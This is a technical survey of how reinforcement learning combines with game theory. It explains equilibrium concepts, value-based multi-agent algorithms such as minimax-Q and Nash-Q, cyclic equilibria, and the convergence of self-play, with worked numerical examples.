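# Combining reinforcement learning with game theory: methods, evidence and unsolved problems

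## Why does a learning agent need game theory?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts and receives rewards, improves by trial and error. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome also depends on what others decide. Reinforcement learning goes back to animal psychology, particularly Edward Thorndike's 1898 experiments with cats in puzzle boxes, and it later adopted the mathematics of optimal control. Game theory developed separately in the 1940s and 1950s, with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and John Nash's work on equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that combine the two fields, including some that beat top professionals at Go and poker and one that reached expert level at Stratego, a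 board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces.

A learning agent needs game theory when it learns alongside other learners, because they violate an assumption that reinforcement learning theory relies on.

### Learning alone

In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the environment's state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

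The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that the best policy earns on average from there on. Values obey the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

A state's value is the expected immediate reward from its best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates these values for a three-cell corridor in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the middle cell, $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V \approx 0.976$. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the first cell.

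An algorithm can also use the equation as an update. It starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side, and takes the result as its next guess. Each sweep over the states shrinks the largest error at least by the factor $\gamma$, so the guesses settle on one answer whatever the starting point. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can do much the same from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards, and corrects it after every step:

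$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers $\alpha$ at a suitable pace. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, shifting probability towards actions that did better than expected.

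### Learning among learners

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. In 1994 Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this leaves no room for other adaptive agents, because any other agent must be treated as part of the environment, with fixed behavior.

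Single-agent reinforcement learning can find the best response to an opponent whose strategy is fixed, without using game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying whatever the agent did in the previous round. The opponent's next move is then a state with two possible values, and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. For a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.6$, Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best policy alternates between defecting and cooperating. Its discounted return from the start is 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation.

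Garrido-Merchán describes several consequences of letting the opponent learn too. The target of the agent's updates moves whenever another agent changes its policy, so even unlimited data need not bring convergence. The agent's stored experience came from a combination of policies that is no longer in use. The values it learns average over everything the opponents have done so far, so they don't correspond to any particular game. The learner loses the guarantee of convergence, but it may still succeed. Littman conceded that researchers had reported striking successes with pairs of Q-learners, although he called the practice mathematically unjustified and prone to "locking up", where both agents stop improving too early.

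His proposal was to change the model. A Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game, has states like a Markov decision process, but in each state several agents choose actions at once. The next state depends on the current state and on everyone's actions, and each agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$. Its value under a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ is

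$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_{i,t}\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\Big]$$

A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and a Markov game with one state is a game that the agents play repeatedly. Most of what follows depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. In a general-sum game, their interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

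The superscript $\pi$ in the formula covers every agent's policy, so the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. A policy that does very well against one opponent may do badly against another. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as a solution to such a game before an agent can learn it.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

Write $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected return under a joint policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given, fixed $\pi_{-i}$. In a Nash equilibrium every player is already playing one, so nobody gains by changing alone:

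$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

In a Nash equilibrium, players draw their actions independently and none can gain by changing its strategy alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. With a single player, the condition is the same as Bellman optimality, so Nash equilibrium looks like the natural way to extend reinforcement learning to many agents. Unlike the single-agent case, however, a game may have many equilibria with different payoffs, and computing even one is PPAD-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

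Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, drops the independence. A mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ that all players know, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by any rule $\phi_i$ for replacing the recommended action with another:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i})\big]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every rule } \phi_i$$

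The game of chicken illustrates the benefit. Two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the mediator recommends that both swerve with probability 1/2, that only the first goes straight with probability 1/4, and that only the second goes straight with probability 1/4. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Obeying then earns $\tfrac23\times 6+\tfrac13\times 2=4.67$ on average, and disobeying earns the same, $\tfrac23\times 7=4.67$, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. The drivers' expected total payoff is 10.5, compared with 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium.

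A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still. A player must decide whether to deviate before hearing its recommendation, which leaves only deviations to one fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every action } a_i'$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The reverse is not true in either case. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a mediator picks one of the three symbols at random and recommends it to both players. They always tie. A player who instead commits in advance to any one symbol also averages 0, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows the other will play rock and can win with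 paper.

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. If all players' average regret goes to zero as they learn, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. So a training run can drive average regret to zero while each player still misses easy chances to earn more.

### Rock-paper-scissors in full

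In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, so an agent that always switches to the best response to its opponent's latest policy will cycle forever. Always playing the same symbol cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the opponent has a winning reply to each symbol.

Littman finds the solution by asking for the largest score $v$ that a policy can guarantee against every reply. With probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ for the three symbols, the requirements are

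$$p_P-p_S\ge v\ \ (\text{against rock}),\qquad p_S-p_R\ge v\ \ (\text{against paper}),\qquad p_R-p_P\ge v\ \ (\text{against scissors})$$

Adding the three lines gives $0\ge 3v$, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. With $v=0$, the lines become $p_P\ge p_S\ge p_R\ge p_P$, so all three probabilities must equal one third. Randomising protects the player from an opponent who moves at the same time and might guess correctly. In games such as backgammon or tic-tac-toe, where players alternate and both see the whole board, some deterministic policy is always as good as the best random one.

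How far is any other policy from this solution? Exploitability measures the distance as half the difference between what each side's best response can achieve, with both results counted in player 1's payoff:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)\;-\;\min_{\pi_2'}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big]$$

The maximum is player 1's payoff from best responding to $\pi_2$, and the minimum is player 1's payoff when player 2 best responds to $\pi_1$. The maximum is never below the value of the game and the minimum is never above it, so their difference is zero only when both equal that value, that is, at a Nash equilibrium. If both players always show rock, a best response earns 1 for either player, so the maximum is 1, the minimum is $-1$, and exploitability is $\tfrac12[1-(-1)]=1$. The table gives the same calculation for three policies, each used by both players.

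| Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Rock earns against it | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some authors report the whole difference without halving it, under the name NashConv, so published numbers can differ by a factor of two.

The table also shows why average reward, the obvious measure of progress in reinforcement learning, is of little use here. Two copies of any of these policies tie on average when playing each other, so the reward curve would be at zero for both the worst policy in the table and the perfect one. It would also stay at zero while two learners kept adapting to each other around the cycle. Because average reward describes a pair of policies, an evaluator who wants to assess one of them has to hold it fixed and look for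 its best response.

In a large game nobody can compute that best response exactly, so the usual substitute is to train one. In his 1994 paper, Littman froze policies for a miniature soccer game and trained a new challenger against each. The two policies produced by ordinary Q-learning won no games against their challengers, although both had beaten a random player more than 99% of the time. Such a test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, because a challenger that finds no weakness may have trained too little.

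### Why minimax play is a sensible target

The procedure that solved rock-paper-scissors, choosing the policy whose worst case is best, is minimax play. For two-player zero-sum games von Neumann proved in 1928 that it makes no difference which side has to commit first:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;=\;\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The common number is the value of the game, and every Nash equilibrium yields it, so "solving the game" has one meaning. Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable. If two laboratories compute different equilibria of the same game, player 1's policy from one and player 2's policy from the other still form an equilibrium. This fails in Chicken, which has one equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another in which they swap roles. If each driver plays its preferred equilibrium, both go straight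 and crash.

An agent that plays its minimax policy earns at least the value of the game on average, no matter who the opponent is or how it learns. In a symmetric game the value is 0, so the agent cannot lose in the long run. This guarantee removes the problem of non-stationarity for the finished policy, but not for the training that produces it.

The drawback of minimax play is that it does not take advantage of anyone. Uniform rock-paper-scissors earns exactly 0 against an opponent who always shows rock, while paper would earn 1 every time. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate this with the 2005 world championship in Toronto. It drew 495 entrants, and the winner credited his success to reading his opponents' minds. An equilibrium player wins half of its matches against anybody, so in a plain nine-round knockout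 of that size it would take the title about once in 500 attempts. Shoham and colleagues admit that the example is partly a joke, and they accept that two computer programs playing each other for long enough would probably end up near the equilibrium. Their warning concerns games with enormous strategy spaces, where players are unlikely to have considered everything they could do.

### A prediction or a target

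Part of the disagreement about equilibrium comes from two ways of reading it. Garrido-Merchán writes that game theorists treat a solution concept as a prediction, which picks out the outcomes at which a story about rational players is consistent, with no claim that anybody will reach them. Reinforcement learning researchers treat the same concept as a target that an algorithm ought to reach. Garrido-Merchán considers Nash equilibrium a good consistency condition but a poor target for learning in general, and coarse correlated equilibrium the reverse. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds a similar divide over what a model is. Economists want to understand the world, and their models include preferences, beliefs and an equilibrium concept. Reinforcement learning researchers want to act in it, and their models consist of a rule for the next state and a reward.

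Shoham and colleagues had complained about this confusion twenty years earlier. Researchers would propose a learning rule, prove that it converged to an equilibrium of the one-round game in certain cases, and stop there, without saying why that result was worth having. The authors asked that every paper declare its purpose, and found five that made sense to them:

- **Computational.** Learning is a way to calculate a solution of the game, such as an equilibrium. The test is whether the calculation works and what it costs.
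- **Descriptive.** The aim is a model of how people, animals or organisations learn, and the test is agreement with their behaviour.
- **Normative.** The question is which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that nobody would gain by switching to a different way of learning.
- **Prescriptive and cooperative.** A designer controls all the agents and wants them to do well jointly. Equilibrium hardly matters, since no agent is free to deviate.
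- **Prescriptive and non-cooperative.** A designer controls one agent and wants it to earn a high reward against a stated class of opponents. Convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

They added that among other agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". In their example the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, row player first, are 1, 0 for Up and Left; 3, 2 for Up and Right; 2, 1 for Down and Left; and 4, 0 for Down and Right. Down is better for the row player whichever column the other player chooses. A column player who learns that the row player plays Down will answer with Left, and they settle at payoffs of 2 and 1. If the row player keeps playing Up instead, the column player learns to answer with Right, and they settle at 3 and 2. An agent that treats its opponent as fixed will never discover that playing Up can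 lead to this better outcome. Aiming for low regret doesn't reward such teaching either, because regret compares an agent only with fixed alternatives against the moves its opponent actually made. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent minimizes regret by defecting every time.

Garrido-Merchán, writing in November 2026, considers the complaint still unanswered. It matters least in two-player zero-sum games, where the computational purpose and the last prescriptive one nearly coincide because computing an equilibrium also yields a policy that is safe against unknown opponents. In other games, authors have to choose between these purposes.

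Methods that combine the two fields fall into several families. Value-based methods keep the Bellman update but replace its maximum with the solution of a small game at each state. Self-play methods train a policy against itself, and many add a regularisation penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy and damps the cycling. Population methods store past policies and repeatedly train a new best response to a mixture of them. Regret minimisation, used in the strongest poker programs, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and is often combined with search during play. Opponent-shaping methods let an agent account for how its own behaviour changes what the others learn.

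## Can value-based reinforcement learning compute an equilibrium directly?

Value-based reinforcement learning can compute an equilibrium directly in two-player zero-sum Markov games, using a method older than the Markov decision process. Shapley (1953) proved in *Stochastic Games* that these games have a value when players discount future rewards, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) recount in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he saw Markov games as a generalisation of Markov decision processes, and learned only after writing his 1994 paper that a convergence proof for the more general model had come first.

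### Shapley's update

In single-agent value iteration, a state's new value is the maximum over the agent's actions. An agent that moves at the same time as an opponent cannot simply take a maximum, because its payoff also depends on the opponent's action $o$. Shapley's update instead builds a payoff matrix for each state. The rows are the agent's actions, the columns are the opponent's, and each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The minimax value of that matrix becomes the state's new value:

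$$V(s)\leftarrow \operatorname{val}\Big[\,r(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,o)\,V(s')\Big],\qquad \operatorname{val}[M]=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a)\,M(a,o)$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a,o)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. If the opponent has only one action, the formula reduces to the Bellman update.

The fixed point is still unique after this change. Suppose two guesses for $V$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. The matrices they produce then differ by at most $\gamma d$ in any entry, because the rewards are the same and the next-state values are multiplied by $\gamma$. A policy that guarantees the agent $v$ in one matrix therefore guarantees at least $v-\gamma d$ in the other. The same holds with the matrices swapped, so their minimax values differ by at most $\gamma d$. Each sweep thus multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so there can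 be only one fixed point. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* prove the theorem using this largest-error measure. With $\gamma=0.9$, an initial error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 sweeps. Solving the final matrix in each state then gives both players an equilibrium policy that depends only on the current state, called a stationary policy.

### Minimax-Q

Shapley's update needs the rewards and transition probabilities for every pair of actions. Minimax-Q, the algorithm that Littman proposed, works from experience instead, as Q-learning does. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action, and after each move it computes

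$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,V(s')\big],\qquad V(s')=\operatorname{val}\big[Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big]$$

Suppose the agent has just received a reward of 1, and its estimates for the next state form this matrix:

$$Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses its first action there. Its expected payoff is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ if the opponent chooses the first column and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ if the opponent chooses the second. The smaller of these is largest at $p=0.4$, where both are 0.2. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the target is $1+0.9\times0.2=1.18$. If the old estimate was 0 and the step size is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.59. If the agent had assumed that the opponent would help it reach the payoff of 2, the new estimate would have been 1.4. If it could not randomise, the new estimate would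 have been 0.05, because either row can leave it with −1.

The agent must see the opponent's action to know which entry to change. It does not need to see the opponent's reward, because in a zero-sum game that is the negative of its own. With more than two actions, it finds the best mixture of actions by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Games such as checkers and Go don't need linear programming because the players alternate, so it is enough to take a maximum over one player's moves and a minimum over the other's.

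Littman's miniature soccer game had a four-by-five grid, five actions per player and 760 states, counting who holds the ball, so the minimax-Q table had 19,000 entries. After a million training steps, the minimax-Q policy trained against a copy of itself won 37.5% of its games against a challenger trained to beat it, and the one trained against a random player won 35.0%. A fully converged policy would break even, so a million steps were too few. Ordinary Q-learning failed this test completely because it looks for deterministic policies, and in this game a defender standing in the right square can block any deterministic attack indefinitely. The ranking of the self-play policies reversed against a fixed opponent that Littman had programmed by hand, with Q-learning winning 76.3% of its games and minimax-Q 53.7%. Littman found that the Q-learning policy had by luck learned a perfect defence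 against that opponent.

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he later did so with Csaba Szepesvári. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every combination of actions in every state. Littman concedes in his retrospective that an uncooperative opponent can prevent this by confining the agent to a small part of the game, and that the agent may then play very badly elsewhere. He prefers the guarantee of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds a model of the game and assigns the highest possible reward to situations it has rarely visited, so that the agent seeks them out. In zero-sum games, R-Max plays close to optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

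### Four ways to extend the update

Equilibria in stationary policies also exist outside zero-sum games. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink extended Shapley's existence result to any number of players with any rewards. The obvious way to compute such an equilibrium is to keep the update and change how it values the next state.

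Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method now known as Nash-Q. Each agent keeps a table for every player, including itself, over the joint action $\mathbf a$ of all players:

$$Q_j(s,\mathbf a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf a)+\alpha\big[r_j+\gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')\big]\quad\text{for every player } j$$

The tables for state $s'$ define a one-shot game called the stage game, and $\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')$ is player $j$'s expected payoff in one of its Nash equilibria. An agent can maintain the other players' tables only if it observes their rewards as well as their actions.

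The convergence proof for Nash Q-learning requires every stage game that arises during learning to have a global optimum (a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff), or every one to have a saddle point (an equilibrium in which no player loses when the others deviate). The agents must also use those equilibria in their updates. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the algorithm on two grid games whose stage games broke these conditions. It always converged in the first, which has a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Even so, pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely than pairs of single-agent Q-learners to find a path that was optimal for both.

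*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) removed the need to see other players' rewards. Instead, the agent is told whether each other player is a friend or a foe. It values the next state by the largest entry for that state in its own Q-table if it has only friends, and by the minimax value if it has only foes. Neither operation can magnify errors, so learning always converges, but the result is an equilibrium only if the labels fit the game. Even with the right labels, agents can fail to coordinate. If two friends each earn 1 for choosing the same one of two doors, both learn the correct value of 1, but one may then pick the left door and the other the right. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a general defect of treating a common-payoff game as one decision over joint actions, because doing so preserves the optimal value but not the information about which optimum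 each agent will choose.

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced Correlated-Q in 2003. It uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which can be found by linear programming. A stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the designer adds a selection rule. The utilitarian rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The egalitarian rule maximizes the payoff of the worst-off player, the plutocratic rule that of the best-off player, and the dictatorial rule that of a chosen player. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proved that certain variants converge in zero-sum and common-payoff games. For other games it reported only experiments, in which the algorithm learned correlated equilibria.

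| Method | Value given to the next state | What the agent must observe | Where theory guarantees an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Minimax value of its own table | All actions, own reward | Two-player zero-sum games |
| Friend-or-foe Q | Largest entry or minimax value of its own table | All actions, own reward, and a label for each player | Games that fit the label, if friends also agree on one optimum |
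| Nash-Q | Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium of all the tables | All actions and all rewards | Games whose stage games all have a global optimum, or all have a saddle point |
| Correlated-Q | Its payoff in a selected correlated equilibrium | All actions and all rewards | Zero-sum and common-payoff games, for certain variants |

### When the stage game has several values

Shapley's argument requires every matrix to have a single value, and that value to change by no more than the largest change in the entries. Neither condition holds in general-sum games. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. This game has three Nash equilibria, which give player 1 a payoff of 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B, and 2/3 when both randomise. The value of the next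 state could therefore be any of these three numbers for player 1, and two agents that select different equilibria will update towards different games.

If the players share a selection rule, they agree on an equilibrium, but the update becomes unstable. Under the utilitarian rule, raising player 1's payoff for A from 2 to 2.01 gives A the higher total, and player 1's value is 2.01. Raising player 2's payoff for B by 0.01 instead gives B the higher total, and player 1's value is 1. Tables that differ by at most 0.01 in any entry therefore give player 1 values that differ by about 1, so the argument that each update shrinks the error no longer works. Hu and Wellman's conditions exclude such cases, because all global optima of a stage game give a player the same payoff, and so do all its saddle points.

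### A game whose action values hide its equilibrium

Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich asked in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (July 2005) whether updates of this kind converge to stationary equilibria in Markov games generally. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) that they do not. Their counterexample has two states and two players, with no simultaneous moves and no chance events. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep, which leaves the game in its current state, or send, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4. The rewards, written as (player 1, player 2), are (1, 0) when player 1 keeps, (0, 3) when player 1 sends, (3, 1) when player 2 keeps and (0, 0) when player 2 sends.

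No deterministic policy pair is stable. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets a return of 9 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends. If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets 5.14 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends too. Player 1 then prefers to keep, because sending back and forth gives it a return of 0, and player 2 responds by keeping again. The only stationary equilibrium is mixed, and in it player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

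Those probabilities do not show up in the action values. At equilibrium, player 1 expects 4 from keeping and 4 from sending, so its own values are consistent with any mixture. It sends two times in three only because that frequency leaves player 2 indifferent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every such game has a twin, with different rewards and a different equilibrium but identical action values. For this game, one twin is easy to calculate:

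| Decision | Rewards in the original | Rewards in the twin | Action values in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In the twin, both players send with probability 1/2. An algorithm that learned all eight action values perfectly could not distinguish the twin from the original. Zinkevich and colleagues observe that also storing state values might help, though they knew of no algorithm that did so. Player 1's value for state 2 is 16/3 in the original and 5 in the twin. Player 1 gets 7 when player 2 keeps and 3 when player 2 sends, so solving $7-4q=16/3$ gives player 2's sending probability in the original, $q=5/12$.

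The algorithm would still have to reach the right values first. When value iteration starts from zero, both players keep in the first sweep. Player 1 switches to sending in the second sweep and player 2 in the third. Player 1 goes back to keeping in the fourth and player 2 in the fifth, and player 1 sends again in the seventh. Nash and correlated selection rules behave alike here because only one player has a choice in each state, and each rule takes that player's best action. Friend-or-foe Q settles, but on the wrong policies, since both players always send if they treat each other as friends and always keep if they treat each other as foes.

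Zinkevich and colleagues suggested treating the cycle itself as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players follow a fixed, repeating sequence of policies on a shared clock, and no player gains by deviating at any step. They proved that the utilitarian update finds one in every two-state game of this kind. They also tested randomly generated games with rewards from 0 to 99. When players took turns, the values settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps 99.99% of the time. In two-player games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, there were 26% of cases where none of the value-iteration methods they tried reached a stationary equilibrium, while the utilitarian update found a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99% of cases. A cyclic policy works only while every player follows the same clock. Littman later wrote that he was not sure the general-sum problem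 can be meaningfully solved at all.

### Too many joint actions, too much to observe

Even where the theory holds, the tables grow exponentially with the number of players. With five actions each, two players have 25 joint actions in every state and ten players have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. Nash-Q needs a table for each player, or 98 million numbers per state for ten players. Yang and colleagues say this growth makes full tables impractical, and they describe sparse Q-learning, which stores a simpler representation of the values, as only a partial solution. A neural network can replace the table, but an exact update still requires the agent to solve a stage game of the same size at each step.

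*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) argues that most of these updates require coordination and heavy computation, and are better understood as ways to calculate an equilibrium than as something self-interested agents would do on their own. An agent that cannot see its opponents' actions, or does not know that it has opponents, cannot fill in the table. Newer work looks for less demanding rules. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a rule in which each player responds only to the payoffs it receives, and proves that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same reward. These are the same two classes in which Greenwald and colleagues could guarantee convergence for correlated-Q in 2005.

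## When does self-play converge to an equilibrium?

In self-play, an agent plays against its current policy, or against earlier versions of it, and learns from the results as if the opponent were part of the environment. Unlike value-based methods, it does not solve a small game at every state. Whether self-play leads to an equilibrium depends largely on whether the players have to randomise.

### When both players see everything

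In backgammon, chess and Go, no player needs to randomise. Each position has a single value, which depends only on the positions that can follow it. Once the learner correctly values the positions one move from the end, it can find the best move one step earlier, and so on back to the opening. A correct value is already based on the best replies, so it stays correct when the opponent's policy changes. The learner still has to try enough moves to find the positions that matter.

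Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by self-play in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and training moved each estimate towards the estimate for the next position. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go with a network that proposed moves and a tree search that looked ahead from them. Training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and predict the final result. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the move with the highest value is sound in such games, but not in games with hidden information.

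### Circling in matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let a player's bias be its probability of heads minus its probability of tails, a number between −1 and 1. If the biases are $x$ and $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $xy$, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

Player 1 gains by moving $x$ in the direction of $y$, and player 2 gains by moving $y$ against the direction of $x$. If both take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, the biases become $x+hy$ and $y-hx$. The cross terms cancel when these are squared and added:

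$$(x+hy)^2+(y-hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+h^2$, however small $h$ is. With $h=0.1$, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and the squared distance grows by 1% per step. If they start at biases of 0.1 and 0, their distance from equilibrium is 0.73 after 400 steps. Soon afterwards, one of them reaches the maximum bias and shows the same side every time.

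Smaller steps slow the spiral, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players go round in a circle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this for Follow the Regularised Leader, a family of learning rules. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, and plays the policy that maximises this total minus a fixed penalty that favours mixing. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play in this limit is Poincaré recurrent, which means that from almost any starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

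Their proof combines two facts. The motion preserves volume when measured in accumulated payoff differences, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. A quantity that measures the distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so play cannot keep moving away from equilibrium. In matching pennies with tiny gradient steps, that quantity is $x^2+y^2$. If no equilibrium uses every action, play ends up moving among the actions that some equilibrium uses. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the recurrence result to games with several moves and hidden information.

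### Average and last iterate

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the average regret of each player in this theorem falls in proportion to $1/t$. They therefore argue that regret analysis cannot distinguish learners that converge from learners that cycle.

The two findings are compatible because regret concerns the average over time. In the matching pennies example, $x$ changes by $hy$ at every step, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_T-x_0)/(hT)$. After the 400 steps above, both players' average biases are within about 0.02 of zero, although their current policies are 0.73 away from equilibrium. More generally, the average policies of low-regret learners approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

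A program that stores its policy in a table can easily keep this average. This is harder with a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their policies. The program must either store every past network or train another network to imitate the mixture. Perolat and colleagues write that the first option uses a lot of memory and the second is prone to error. Much of the work since 2020 has therefore aimed for convergence of the last iterate, the policy that the program holds when training stops.

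### A pull towards a reference policy

Suppose each player also pays a small penalty for straying from uniform play, which adds a pull of strength $t$ towards a bias of zero. The updates become

$$x\leftarrow x+h(y-tx),\qquad y\leftarrow y-h(x+ty)$$

and the squared distance from equilibrium now changes by the factor $(1-ht)^2+h^2$ at every step.

| Step size $h$ | Pull $t$ | Factor for squared distance, per step | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
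|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9125 | 0.01 |
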